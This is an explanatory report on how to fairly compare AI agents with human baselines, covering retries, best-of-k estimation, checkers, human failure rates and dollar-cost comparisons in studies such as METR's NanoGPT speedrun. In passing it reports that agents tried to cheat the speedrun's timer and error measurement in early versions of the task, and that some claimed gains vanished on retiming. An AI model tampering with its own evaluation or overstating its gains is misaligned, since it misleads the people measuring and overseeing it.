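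Neither side had labelled examples of the final test, and several participants said this was what made the work hard. The agent wrote its own tests instead, which were misleading. Opus 4.8's builds improved by an average of 16.9 points on those tests during the attempt, but by 3.2 points on the final test.

### People without AI tools in 2026

For much software work, a person working without AI no longer represents how professionals work. METR (2026) tried to repeat an experiment from early 2025 in which AI tools had slowed experienced open-source developers by about 20%. For the new study, which began in August 2025, significantly more developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI. METR thinks the study probably underestimates the benefit of AI because these developers are missing from it.

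Unaided baselines have the same recruitment problem. People who still agree to work without AI may differ from the rest of their profession, and people who normally rely on it may be slower without it than they once were. An evaluator can at least ask recruits how often they use AI and report how many people refused to work without it.

An employer's realistic alternative to an agent is usually a developer with an AI assistant, so the better baseline for employers lets people use assistants freely. For a long-term trend such as METR's, unaided people are still the right baseline. If an assistant cuts a four-hour task to one hour, a new baseline would count it as a one-hour task, and an agent that solved it would seem less capable than before. The human conditions behind a trend need to stay the same from year to year, even when few people still work without assistants.

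### Knowledge from before the attempt

A comparison is invalid if the model has seen the answer to the test, but not if it only knows the field well. Research tasks depend heavily on knowledge of the field, whoever does them. Jaffe and Sherburn used a model to classify the experts' final TasteVal submissions and found that 20% followed an existing recipe, 72% combined published methods and 8% changed the structure of one. No expert submission contained an entirely new component, and neither did any of the 540 model submissions they classified. Removing what a model has read about the field would therefore remove part of the skill being tested.

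Paying people to prepare reduces the model's advantage. TasteVal's experts knew only the general topic during their 4 to 16 hours of paid reading, so they could not start on the task itself. At $119 an hour, this preparation costs roughly $480 to $1,900 per person. Whether it should count towards the human budget depends on the claim being made. A company pays for this preparation when it hires a newcomer, but not again for each project once its researchers know the field.

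It is harder to rule out that a model has seen the answer beforehand than that a person has. METR keeps most HCAST tasks private so that developers don't train on them, even by accident. Jaffe and Sherburn also require that no solution exists online and that copying the solution to a similar problem would not score well. Two AppSci-Bench tasks, on airline bookings and banking, reuse test cases from a public benchmark. Srivastava and colleagues searched the agents' files and logs for leaked answers, and a person who read all 348 matches found no real leak. They also checked that the agent did not recognise the original benchmark. These checks can't prove that a model never saw the cases in training, but the score of 0.09 on banking suggests that it had not memorised useful answers for that task.

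AI help for baseliners can hide this problem. If Opus 4.8 had memorised a solution, the people using it could have benefited too, and the two sides could look evenly matched only because they shared that solution. An evaluator can check for this by adding new, private tasks of similar difficulty. If both sides score much lower on the private tasks, they may have been drawing on the same memorised answers.

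## Counting retries, best scores and failed attempts

Even when evaluators give people and agents the same hours, tools and information, they still have to decide how many tries each gets and which ones count. Suppose an agent solves a task in 30% of two-hour tries and a person solves it in 60% of eight-hour tries. With one try each, the person is twice as likely to succeed. With four tries, or eight hours in total, the agent has a 76% chance of solving the task at least once.

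### The chance that at least one try succeeds

If one try succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. Tries are independent when the outcome of one doesn't change the chances of the others. The chances of failure then multiply, so all k tries fail with probability (1 − p)^k. In every other case, at least one succeeds:

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If the agent has a 30% chance of succeeding in each two-hour attempt, the chance that at least one of four attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.7⁴ = 0.76. Making k attempts and reporting the best one is called best-of-k, and people can benefit from it too. If two people each spend eight hours on the task, the chance that at least one of them succeeds is 1 − 0.4² = 0.84, which puts people ahead again. But that takes 16 hours in total, enough for the agent to make eight attempts and reach 0.94.

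Attempts are not independent when they share a cause of failure, such as an ambiguous instruction or a broken software package. They are also not independent when notes from an earlier attempt are available in a later one, which may prevent a mistake or cause it to be repeated.

Applying the formula to an average success rate over many tasks is another error. GPT-5, for example, always solved about a third of METR's tasks of around two hours and never solved another third. If it solved the rest half the time, its average success rate would be 0.5, and the formula would give a 0.94 chance of success within four tries. But retries would help only on that last third, so the true figure would be about 0.65. Evaluators should apply the formula to each task separately and then average.

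Assuming that all problems are equally hard can greatly overstate the benefit of retries. *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024) cites results from AlphaCode, a program-writing system that solved over 15% of problems with 1,000 retries and over 30% with a million. A problem counted as solved if one of the system's top ten answers was correct. If every problem had been equally hard, solving 15% after 1,000 tries would imply a success rate of about one in 6,000 per try, and a million tries would have solved practically everything. Some problems must have been much harder than others, although AlphaCode may also have failed some because it left correct answers out of its top ten.

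Kapoor and colleagues also tested simple retries on 164 short programming problems. They called a model up to five times per problem and raised its temperature (a setting that controls randomness) so that later tries would differ more from earlier ones. They found no significant difference in accuracy between this method and the best of the elaborate agents published for the same problems, one of which cost over 50 times as much. A higher score may therefore come from extra tries rather than a better agent, so a report should state k, the number of tries allowed.

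### Recognising the successful try

The 0.76 in the example is the chance that at least one of the four solutions is correct, but someone still has to identify a correct one. If the agent can't tell which solutions are correct and submits one at random, its chance of success is still 0.3. A majority vote can help when the answers are short and the wrong ones differ from each other, but four long programs will rarely be identical.

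Agents can do better with a checker, such as a set of test cases. In the programming experiment, the model retried only if its code failed the examples supplied with the problem. Most checkers make mistakes, though. Suppose that a checker accepts every correct solution and one in five wrong ones, and the agent submits the first solution that passes. Each try then has a 0.3 chance of producing a correct submission, a 0.14 chance of producing a wrong one and a 0.56 chance of leading to another try. Over four tries:

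chance of a correct submission = 0.3 × (1 + 0.56 + 0.56² + 0.56³) ≈ 0.61

The agent now roughly matches the person's 0.6. Even with unlimited tries, it could not exceed 0.3 ÷ 0.44, or about 0.68, because a wrong solution sometimes passes before the agent finds a correct one.

Agents often write their own tests, and these can be too easy. In AppSci-Bench, where models build agents for businesses, Srivastava and colleagues found that 86 of 132 builds got a near-perfect score on tests the builder had written, which had a median of only 7.5 cases. If several versions of a program get full marks, the tests can't show which is best. The researchers also examined 24 steps in which Opus 4.8 tried to improve its work. In six, the score on its own tests rose while the score on the hidden test stayed the same. When both scores changed, they moved in the same direction 10 times out of 11. The model's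 tests were therefore informative, but they made some useless changes look like progress.

People seem to be better at judging such scores. Jaffe and Sherburn report that the strongest experts in TasteVal first measured how much results varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated a run to check a result.

If a person does the checking, that work belongs in the agent's budget. Reviewing four solutions for half an hour each takes two hours of skilled labour, a quarter of the time the person in the example needed for the whole attempt.

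### Splitting a fixed number of hours

An agent with eight hours can make one long run or several short ones. If each run lasts t hours out of a total of T and succeeds with probability p(t), the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p(t))^(T ÷ t)

The best split depends on how quickly p(t) rises with time and on whether the agent has a checker. The success rates per run in this table are invented:

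| How the agent uses eight hours | Success rate per run | With a perfect checker | Without a checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 runs of 30 minutes | 0.02 | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| 4 runs of 2 hours | 0.30 | 0.76 | 0.30 |
| 2 runs of 4 hours | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 1 run of 8 hours | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 |

With a perfect checker, the agent does best with two or four runs. Without one, it does best using all eight hours on a single run, which is also the only way it can beat the person's 0.6. Half-hour runs do poorly in both cases because they usually end before the agent has a solution. The best split also varies for real agents. When McFadyen and colleagues split token budgets, short runs helped a lot on some benchmarks but hurt several newer models on hard mathematics.

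Evaluators should choose the split using separate practice tasks. If they try all four splits on the real test and report the highest result, they add a second best-of-k selection to the first.

A single human attempt can also contain several tries. In eight hours, a person may abandon one approach, start again and test the result before submitting it. For a fair comparison, both sides should get the same total time and the same number of final submissions, with no limit on restarts. On METR's short tasks, Kwa and colleagues gave baseliners only one try at multiple-choice questions, to prevent guessing, but let them keep trying fill-in-the-blank questions until they answered correctly or decided to skip.

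Dividing eight hours among four people would usually be wasteful, because each would first have to read and understand the task. Four copies of an agent lose less time to this, and they can run at the same time and use up the eight hours in two. They may need four graphics processors to do so, so giving agents and people the same total hours doesn't guarantee that they have the same hardware or deadline.

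### Estimating best-of-k from a larger sample

An evaluator who makes exactly four runs learns only whether that particular group included a success. More runs give a steadier estimate. If c out of n runs succeed, the evaluator can consider every possible group of k runs and count the groups with no success:

estimated best-of-k = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With ten runs and three successes, 35 of the 210 possible groups of four contain no success, so the estimate is 1 − 35/210 = 0.83. Putting the observed rate of 0.3 into the simpler formula gives 0.76. The simpler formula's estimates are too low on average, because one success too few in the sample lowers the result by more than one success too many raises it.

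The same approach works for continuous scores. The evaluator takes the highest score in each possible group of k runs and averages these maximums. Suppose an agent's six runs score 0.6, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.3, where 1 is the expert's score. The average score is 0.95, which is below the expert's. The estimated best of two is 1.10 and the estimated best of three is about 1.18, both above the expert's.

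A sample of n runs can't support an estimate of the chance of success in k tries if k is larger than n. If an agent fails all ten of its runs, the estimate is zero for any k up to ten. Yet an agent with a 5% chance per try would fail ten times in a row about 60% of the time, and it would almost certainly succeed at least once in 100 tries. A safety evaluator who sees ten failures therefore can't rule out success by an attacker who can make 100 attempts.

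### Choosing the best run without seeing the final score

In the six-run example, the evaluator picked winners by their final scores, but a user normally has to choose before knowing how well a solution will work on new data. TasteVal separates these two situations by making validation scores visible and keeping test scores hidden. To measure best-of-k, Jaffe and Sherburn keep the run with the best validation score, report its test result and add up the cost of all k runs.

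The choice of score can change the result, as these invented runs show:

| Run | Validation score | Test score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.10 | 1.00 |
| B | 1.05 | 1.15 |
| C | 0.95 | 0.90 |

An agent that picks the run with the best validation score submits run A and ties with the expert at 1.00. If the evaluator instead reports the run with the best test score, run B, the agent appears to beat the expert by 15%. Part of that lead may be luck, since choosing the highest of several noisy scores favours runs whose scores were raised by noise.

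Choosing each run's submission by test score can also distort comparisons between models. Jaffe and Sherburn measured how far each run's chosen submission fell short of the best one the run had produced. The gap was smallest for the weakest and strongest models, larger for those in between, and unusually large for OpenAI's o3. Reporting every run's best test score would therefore help mid-strength models most.

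For some tasks, success is obvious. A hacker knows at once whether a password works, so an evaluator of hacking ability can reasonably count any success among k tries. Success is less obvious for a research result or a large piece of software, so the evaluator should let the agent choose one submission using only information available during the attempt.

### Timing only the people who succeeded

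People often fail too, but METR leaves most of their failures out of its time horizons. Kwa and colleagues counted 558 human attempts on HCAST and RE-Bench, of which 286 (51%) succeeded. An appendix to their paper gives a total of about 460 attempts, which would make the success rate 62%. On HCAST, METR uses only successful human attempts to set a task's length, but every failed agent run lowers the agent's success rate.

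Averaging only the successful human times usually makes tasks look shorter than they are. Suppose five people would need 2, 3, 5, 9 and 14 hours to finish a task, and the two slowest give up after six hours. The geometric mean of the three successful times is 3.1 hours, but it would have been 5.2 hours if everyone had finished. An agent that can do this task then gets credit for a three-hour task instead of a five-hour one.

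Kwa and colleagues expect the bias to be largest on long tasks, where often fewer than half of baseliners succeed. They may therefore have underestimated both the best agents' horizons and the pace of improvement. Errors in estimated task lengths probably lead to overestimates of the best agents' horizons, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

Failures also influenced which tasks METR used and how it rated them. If no baseliner had succeeded at a task, METR staff estimated its length. METR started with 71 candidates for its suite of very short tasks and removed the five that more than one person had failed. This helps explain why people succeeded in 236 of 249 attempts at the remaining tasks.

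METR used only the times from successful human attempts, for two reasons. Measuring how people's success rate on each task rises with time would have required far more attempts than METR could practically collect. Many people also failed for reasons that don't apply to models, such as lacking the right expertise, being interrupted or getting bored.

Timing only successful attempts is a sensible way to measure how long a task takes someone who can do it. An employer who also pays for failed attempts needs to know the total hours worked divided by the number of successes. In the example, the five people worked 22 hours in total and produced three solutions, or 7.3 hours per success, which is more than twice the task's official length.

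### Why baseliners gave up

METR's bonuses for success and speed gave baseliners a reason to abandon long tasks for others that were likely to pay more. Suppose an eight-hour task offers an $800 bonus and a contractor has a 25% chance of finishing it. Attempting it is worth an average of $25 an hour in bonuses. A one-hour task with a $100 bonus and an 80% chance of success is worth $80 an hour. The contractor can expect to earn more by switching, even if they might have solved the longer task by persisting.

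This arrangement suited METR's purpose of collecting times from successful attempts. But it was a poor way to measure how often people can succeed, which helps to explain why METR estimated the average baseliner's time horizon at only an hour to an hour and a half. GPT-5's longer horizon doesn't show that it is more capable than the baseliners, because many of them stopped trying.

### Comparing agents with human success rates

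A time horizon normally uses the same success rate, such as 50%, for tasks of every length. A 2026 proposal would instead compare the agent's success rate with people's at each length and report the longest tasks on which the agent is at least as reliable as people.

On METR's curve for people, the success rate is about 84% on five-minute tasks and 22% on 16-hour tasks. A 50% standard therefore obscures the fact that an agent that succeeds half the time is much worse than people on the short tasks and more than twice as reliable on the long ones.

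The new horizon is the task length at which the agent's curve crosses the human one. If h_A and h_H are the 50% horizons of the agent and people, and β_A and β_H control how steeply their success rates fall, the curves cross at

t = (h_A^β_A ÷ h_H^β_H)^(1 ÷ (β_A − β_H))

For GPT-5, h_A is 137 minutes and β_A is about 0.84. For people, h_H is 98 minutes and β_H is about 0.56. GPT-5 is more reliable than people on tasks shorter than roughly four and a half hours, where the curves cross. People are more reliable beyond that point because their success rate falls more slowly as tasks get longer.

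The main objection is that the baseliners behind the human curve were weakly motivated. METR also paid them for no more than eight hours per task, so someone who needed 16 hours had little chance of finishing. Better incentives and more time would probably raise human success rates, especially on long tasks.

Such a change could greatly alter the result. With METR's existing human data, the same calculation gives Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 444 billion minutes, or about 840,000 years, because its curve is almost as steep as the human one and the two barely converge. If people succeeded at 50% of 16-hour tasks instead of 22%, Opus 4.5's horizon would fall to 36 minutes, even though its own results would be unchanged.

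The proposal compares the right quantities for a claim that agents match people, but the existing human data are too weak to support that claim. To collect better data, evaluators would need to assign people to tasks in advance, pay them for their hours with a bonus for finishing, and offer no easier work to switch to. They would also need to count everyone who started and record why each person stopped, so that the human success rate includes failures from lack of skill but excludes those caused by events such as a power cut.

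### Which attempts each side may count

TasteVal compares the best expert on each task with the average of a model's six runs, which favours people. With 24 experts for eight tasks, each task has three experts on average. If the model's and experts' scores followed the same bell curve, the best of two experts would score about 0.56 standard deviations above the model's average, and the best of three about 0.85. A model that ties with this baseline is therefore probably better than a typical expert. Opus 5.5 came out ahead despite this handicap, which strengthens the result.

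One of TasteVal's other rules favours models. When Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 refused a task, Jaffe and Sherburn treated the refusals as missing data instead of failures. That is reasonable for measuring skill, but an employer who needed the task done would count a refusal as a failure.

AppSci-Bench's comparison with single human attempts favours the agent, because it averages only the agent's successful builds. If one build in ten failed and counted as zero, Opus 4.8's average of 0.54 would fall to about 0.49. The benchmark's main ranking of models uses a much stricter rule. It takes the lowest score from three builds on each test case, and a single failed build reduces the whole task's score to zero. Opus 4.8's best overall result under this rule is 39.9%.

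A worst-of-k score, which counts a task as solved only if all k tries succeed, measures reliability and can differ greatly from best-of-k. If an agent succeeds in 80% of independent tries, it has a 99% chance of succeeding at least once in three tries but only a 51% chance of succeeding in all three. A buyer who can check and discard bad work may care about best-of-k, but someone who has to use whatever the agent produces needs the worst-of-k score.

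The choice of human attempt matters just as much. In AppSci-Bench, people average 0.58 when both attempts at each task are counted, slightly ahead of the agent's 0.54. Counting only the better attempt at each task raises the human average to 0.66, while counting only the worse one lowers it to 0.49, below the agent's score.

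## Comparing people and agents at equal cost

Hours of labour, tokens and processor time can't be added together until each has a price. METR's July 2026 study of the NanoGPT speedrun priced all the work of six agents and compared it with human labour.

### Converting both sides to money

The cost of one attempt is a sum of quantities multiplied by prices:

cost of an attempt = working hours × wage + tokens × token price + processor hours × processor price + other charges

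Other charges include paid software services. Dividing the total by the chance of success gives the cost per success, which Erol, El and colleagues (2025) call the cost-of-pass in *Cost-of-Pass*. An agent that costs $5 per attempt and succeeds one time in ten therefore costs $50 per correct answer. If it never succeeds, its cost-of-pass is infinite, however cheap its tokens are. For the same reason, a model with cheaper tokens can cost more per success. Erol and colleagues calculated the cost of solving problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, when a user can choose between a model and a human expert for each problem. The average was $14.67 per problem with GPT-4o mini and $2.03 with o3-mini, a reasoning model whose tokens cost more.

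Erol and colleagues assume that a qualified expert almost always succeeds. METR's baseliners succeeded in only about half of their attempts, so an evaluator should divide by the success rate on the human side too. Someone also has to check each result, whoever produced it. The following figures are invented:

| | Person | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Labour at $120 an hour | 10 hours = $1,200 | none |
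| Model use | none | $40 |
| Experiment compute at $2.50 an hour | 20 hours = $50 | 40 hours = $100 |
| Cost of an attempt | $1,250 | $140 |
| One hour of review | $120 | $120 |
| Chance of success | 80% | 25% |
| Cost per success, with review | $1,713 | $1,040 |

The agent is nine times cheaper per attempt but only 1.6 times cheaper per success, mostly because each of its failures takes up an hour of the reviewer's time.

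### Review and repair

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) measured these costs for 220 tasks from 44 occupations. An expert took an average of 404 minutes ($361) to do a task and 109 minutes ($86) to review a model's version. GPT-5's version cost about 76 cents, or 1/474 of the expert's cost. In blind comparisons, experts preferred GPT-5's version 39% of the time.

Suppose an expert lets the model try once, reviews the result and does the whole task again if it isn't good enough. If M is the cost of the model's attempt, R the cost of review, H the cost of doing the task by hand and w the model's win rate, then

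expected cost = M + R + (1 − w)·H

For GPT-5, this comes to about $307. The expert working alone costs 1.18 times as much, so the saving shrinks from 474-fold to 15%. If the expert instead keeps asking the model for new versions until one is good enough, the expected cost is (M + R) ÷ w, or about $222, and working alone costs 1.63 times as much.

In both cases, the model saves money only if w exceeds (M + R) ÷ H, which is about 24% for GPT-5's costs. GPT-4o won 12.5% of comparisons, so letting it try first raised the total cost by about 11%, even though its work was over 5,000 times cheaper than the expert's.

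In one respect, the method probably underestimates the savings, because it treats every version that loses to the expert's as worthless. When other experts examined a sample of GPT-5's losing versions, they most often judged the work usable but weaker. A real user would often repair such work instead of starting again.

Other simplifications favour the model. Patwardhan and colleagues leave out the cost of catastrophic mistakes, such as a wrong diagnosis, which reviewers found in about 3% of GPT-5's failures. The figure for repeated tries also applies the average win rate to every task. If the model can never do some of the tasks, an expert who kept asking would keep paying to review failed attempts.

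Review time varies widely between kinds of work. METR's maintainers needed three and a half minutes on average to review a change to their own code, so the 109 minutes from GDPval would be a poor default for software.

### What a 1% improvement costs people

In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers change a training script so that a small language model reaches a fixed prediction error sooner on eight H100 processors. Between May 2024 and April 2026, 38 contributors set 82 records and cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR (2026) pointed out in April that contests with such a long history give a rough idea of how much human effort each gain took.

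METR estimated that effort in two ways. It first interviewed two leading contributors about six of their records, which together made training 9.8% faster. They remembered spending about 142 hours on these records, or 14 to 15 hours per 1% speedup. Most of the time went into ideas that failed.

METR also had a language model, Opus 4.6, read the code and discussion behind each record and estimate the hours an experienced engineer would have needed. The model's estimates averaged 10 hours per 1%. On the six records from the interviews, the contributors had reported 1.58 times as many hours as the model estimated, so METR multiplied all of its estimates by 1.58. This gives about 16 hours per 1%, which costs $2,400 at $150 an hour and which METR rounded to $2,500.

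Six records are a weak basis for the correction. The correction's 95% interval runs from 1.07 to 2.62, and that uncertainty alone would put the cost of a 1% improvement anywhere from about $1,600 to $3,900. The model's estimates for individual records were also poor. One contributor spent 40 hours reading and experimenting before submitting a small change, but the model's estimate was about seven hours.

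METR's count of human hours is too low because it leaves out several kinds of work. One contributor estimated that he had spent about 500 hours over the year thinking and talking about ideas, which METR did not count. That would add about 28 hours to each of his 18 records, while the six records covered in the interviews took an average of 24 hours each. METR also left out the work of researchers whose papers inspired some of the records, and of people who tried to set a record but never did.

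METR found no clear rise in the effort needed for each 1% improvement after the 19th record, even though training time fell by another 57%. It therefore drew the human score curve as a straight line, but doubts that this would hold over a wider range. The earliest records cost only about $200 per 1%, because contributors were mostly importing known techniques.

### Six agents with up to $10,000 each

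METR then ran agents based on six models. Each agent started from record 78, set in March 2026 with a training time of 85.56 seconds, and could spend up to $10,000 on tokens and processor time over five days. It had continuous access to four machines with eight H100s each and could run experiments on them in parallel. The scaffold encouraged agents to continue when they declared themselves finished early.

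The starting point was a compromise. METR first started agents from a November 2024 record, but some models' training had covered later records. Opus 4.7 wrote that it would apply "known speedrun improvements". METR did not use those runs as evidence, and it found no sign that any model's training had covered records after number 78. However, by that record contributors had already used AI to find some of the improvements, which left fewer easy ones for the agents.

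METR saw agents try to cheat in early versions of the task, so it moved the timer and the final error measurement into files that the agents could not edit.

In the results METR checked, Opus 4.8 made training about 1.5% faster and GPT-5.5 made it about 1% faster. A model's expenditure horizon is the largest budget at which it still matches people. Four of the six models had horizons between $600 and $3,300, while GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 had horizons of zero.

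METR compares these sums with the roughly $250,000 of human labour that went into all 82 records and concludes that agents working alone have had little effect on progress in the speedrun. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* notes that the study did not include newer models such as Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5.

### Why the best score so far overstates progress

Training times vary between runs of the same code. In one speedrun submission, the contributor reran the current record, officially 86.10 seconds, and got 86.74. That 0.7% difference is about half of Opus 4.8's total gain. Contributors therefore time the old and new code on the same machine and subtract the difference between the two times from the official record.

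An agent that tests many versions and keeps the fastest will favor versions whose timings were fast by chance. Suppose none of its changes has any effect and single timings follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.3%. On average, the fastest of ten versions will appear about 0.5% faster than the original, and the fastest of 650 about 0.9%. GPT-5.5 produced about 650 versions in its run, so noise of this size could have produced an apparent gain nearly as large as its real one.

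Averaging several timings reduces the false gain. METR told agents to time promising versions eight times, and averaging eight timings reduces the standard deviation by a factor of √8, or about 2.8. In the invented example, the false gain from 650 versions would fall to about 0.3%. Some of it remains because the agent still chooses the winner using the same timings it reports.

METR removed most of the rest by timing the winning versions again. It did at least 40 new runs of every version that an agent had claimed as progress, and of the three best versions from each $500 of spending. A version that was only lucky the first time is unlikely to be lucky again. All the gains that GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 had claimed disappeared when retimed.

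### Changing the assumed cost of human work

Because the human cost is so uncertain, METR recalculated the expenditure horizons of its two best models with a lower and a higher figure:

| Human cost of a 1% improvement | Opus 4.8's horizon | GPT-5.5's horizon |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

The order of the models reverses in the first row, though METR describes it as roughly preserved. Dividing each horizon by the human cost gives the improvement at which the agent and people are equal. In the first row, that improvement is 0.12% for Opus 4.8 and 0.16% for GPT-5.5, a difference far too small to show which model is better.

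The same division explains why the horizons jump so much. In the second and third rows, Opus 4.8 and people reach the same improvement at 1.32% and 1.44%, both close to the agent's final gain. The agent's curve is nearly flat there, so its horizon grows almost in proportion to the human cost. At $1,000 per 1%, people overtake the agent while it is still making its first small gains. Reducing the human cost by a factor of 2.5 therefore reduces the horizon by a factor of more than 27.

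The $14,400 figure also exceeds METR's $10,000 limit for a run, so it presumably rests on the assumption that Opus 4.8 would have found nothing more. If the agent had continued to improve, its horizon would be longer.

METR argues that the improvement at the crossing is more stable than the horizon. The figures support this for human costs between $2,500 and $10,000, but not for $1,000. A reader who thinks that the speedrun's contributors work quickly, or would accept a lower wage, should therefore rely little on the headline figure of $3,300.

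### Experiments and rejected improvements

Experiments accounted for about 70% to 90% of the cost of most agent runs, but METR counted only labour in the human cost. The two contributors it interviewed had each used about $3,000 to $4,000 of processor time for all their records. They mostly tested ideas on a single processor, and one said the bottleneck was "ideas, not compute". Their spending was roughly $150 to $200 per 1% improvement, so including it would raise the human cost by less than a tenth.

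The agents' experiment costs are much larger, and METR thinks its scaffold made them inefficient. Yet cheaper experiments would hardly change the horizons. If Opus 4.8's 1.5% improvement had cost nothing, people would still have overtaken it at $3,750, which is what the human labour for a 1.5% improvement costs. The inefficiency has a much larger effect on the relative cost of reaching a fixed score. If experiments made up 80% of Opus 4.8's first $3,300 of spending, eliminating them would have made the same improvement five times cheaper, although the agent could hardly have found it without any experiments.

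Speed gains are also worth less if nobody wants to use the code. METR asked the speedrun's maintainer which changes he would accept from the two best agents. He estimated that about 70% of the ideas were acceptable, but these accounted for only about 60% of Opus 4.8's speed gain and 50% of GPT-5.5's. He particularly liked GPT-5.5's redesign of the script's data loading, and rejected changes that worked only because they fitted the exact error target. He described most of the agents' work as fiddling with settings, which would help little with other models.

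The human cost curve includes only accepted records, so a fair comparison should count only the agents' acceptable changes. Counting only those leaves an improvement of about 0.9% for Opus 4.8 and 0.5% for GPT-5.5, which people could match for about $2,250 and $1,250 respectively. METR marked this estimate on its chart but left it out of the sensitivity test. The agents' costs also leave out the maintainer's time.

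### What agents cost per hour of human work

NanoGPT is a single task, but in December 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord estimated agents' costs across METR's time-horizon suite, using a chart METR published with its evaluation of GPT-5. He divided the cost of running an agent on a task by the hours the task takes a person. For example, a $30 run on a task that takes a person three hours costs $10 an hour, however long the agent takes.

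Ord estimated that agents cost between $0.40 an hour (Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and $40 an hour (o3) at the task lengths where each was cheapest, compared with about $120 an hour for a human software engineer. Costs rose steeply as tasks approached the limit of what an agent could do. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks (about $10 per task) and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks ($240 per task). On tasks at its time horizon of an hour and a half, o3 cost $350 an hour.

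Since an agent fails half the time on tasks as long as its time horizon, the cost per success is twice the cost per attempt, or $700 an hour for o3. Ord concluded that METR's trend may partly reflect growing spending, and that employers may have to wait for prices to fall before they can afford what agents can already do.

There are several reasons to treat his figures with caution:

- METR's prices for the OpenAI models were apparently estimates based on what o1 had cost. Ord himself suspected that the true costs were several times lower.
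- METR wanted to find each agent's best performance and did not try to save money. Ord therefore had to decide where each curve levelled off, and his rule for doing so was partly arbitrary.
- Some agents held back their answers until their budget had almost run out, which made success look more expensive than it needed to be.
- The chart covered only a few models, all on METR's tasks.

The figures are also out of date. None of the AI Security Institute's long hacking runs of March 2026 cost more than $60. For a task that takes a person eight hours, that is at most $7.50 per attempt for each hour the person would need.

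In *Expenditure on Agents*, Cunningham (2026) argues that agents can usually either do a task more cheaply than people or not do it at all. If Ord's estimate for o3 is right, tasks near its time horizon were an exception because o3 could do them but cost more than people. Prices several times lower would bring most of that cost below the human wage.

### The case against money as a common unit

An agent's cost can change without any change in its skill. METR (2026) cites Gundlach and colleagues' finding that a fixed level of capability becomes much cheaper over time, while the best available performance continues to require more spending. Engineering improvements can also lower costs. The TasteVal team cut the cost of its researcher model about fivefold by reusing stored text more effectively. If an agent does better when an evaluator repeats an equal-cost comparison a year later, the reason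 may be a lower price rather than greater skill.

Wages also vary, which changes the cost comparison without changing what the agent or the engineer can do. METR's $150 an hour equals a salary of $300,000 a year, which it considers reasonable for a junior AI researcher. Jaffe and Sherburn valued their experts' time at $119 an hour. At that wage, the 16 hours of work needed for a 1% improvement cost about $1,900, and Opus 4.8's horizon could be no more than about $2,900, even if its 1.5% improvement had been free. For an engineer who earns $40 an hour, a 1% improvement would cost only $640, less than in METR's cheapest case.

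METR defends using money as the measure because it reflects the choice a laboratory faces between people and agents, and because experiments are a large part of the cost of research on the most capable models. For readers who prefer time, METR suggests dividing the dollar amount by the human wage. This converts Opus 4.8's $3,300 horizon to 22 hours of human work, although this is an awkward measure when most of the agent's spending went on processors.

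This is a good reply for anyone making such decisions, if they use their own prices. It is a weaker defence of using money to measure skill over several years. For that purpose, an evaluator can keep the original quantities, such as hours and tokens, and recalculate every year's results at the same prices.

A laboratory also needs to know when to stop spending on the agent. METR proposes calculating how much the agent saves at each budget:

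saving = s_H⁻¹(s_A(x)) − x

The agent's saving is what people would have to spend to match its score, minus what the agent spent. In the invented example from earlier, the agent scored 30 for $500. People would have to spend $1,700 to match that, so the agent saved $1,200. At $2,000 it scored 40, which would cost people about $2,860, so it saved only $860. Of these two budgets, the laboratory should choose $500 and then switch to people, although the agent's expenditure horizon is $3,000.

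A small agent budget can therefore be very valuable. Cunningham shows that a firm that spends the optimal amount gets value per dollar equal to 1 divided by the elasticity. The elasticity is the percentage by which value rises when spending rises by 1%. With invented elasticities of 0.1 for agents and 0.5 for people, a dollar would return $10 of value from agents and $2 from people. Agents' share of the budget would then greatly understate their share of the value.

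Some laboratories already use agents enough for the decision to matter. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the company's median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October, at the prices outside customers pay, and that researchers at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth. At METR's rate of $150 an hour, eight hours of a researcher's own work costs $1,200. Researchers said they would give up a median of 30% of their team's computing power to keep the best coding agents for three months. When asked separately about giving up staff, they gave a median of 40%. These answers are hypothetical, and OpenAI's own cost of running its models may be well below the listed price.

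These researchers work with agents, whereas the NanoGPT study compared agents working alone with human labour. METR's pilot study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), randomly assigned participants either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 to help them speed up a fine-tuning script in eight hours of active working time. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that the others reached in eight. At $150 an hour, the 3.6 hours saved are worth $540, so Fable 5 would be cheaper for this task if it cost less than $540 more to use than Opus 4.6.

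## Judging published claims that agents match or beat people

Published comparisons of agents and people rarely match every budget. Some mismatches could reverse the result, while others only limit what it applies to. The size of the winner's lead helps readers tell which kind of mismatch they are looking at.

### Whether a mismatch could reverse the result

Suppose an agent scores 70 after 16 hours and people score 60 after eight. If the agent had scored 66 after eight hours, it still wins at equal time, but by 6 points instead of 10. If it had scored only 55 by then, people were ahead at equal time and the claim fails.

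If a budget mismatch could have added only part of the winner's margin, the winner still leads, though possibly by less. If it could have added the whole margin or more, the lead could disappear or reverse. A mismatch that put the winner at a disadvantage makes the claim stronger, as with Opus 5.5's lead over the best experts in TasteVal.

Scores saved during a run show how much extra time improved the result, and rescoring the winning solution shows how much of its score was luck. If a developer publishes neither, outsiders can't estimate d, and the claim should cover only the budgets each side had.

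Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports a result that reverses depending on which moments are tested. Anthropic took 129 moments at which one of its researchers, working with its model Claude, had taken a detour. It showed several models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. Mythos Preview won 64% of the time, but Anthropic had deliberately picked moments at which the researcher's choice could be improved. In a second set of 127 moments, where the researcher's choice was already strong, the models won only about 20% of the time.

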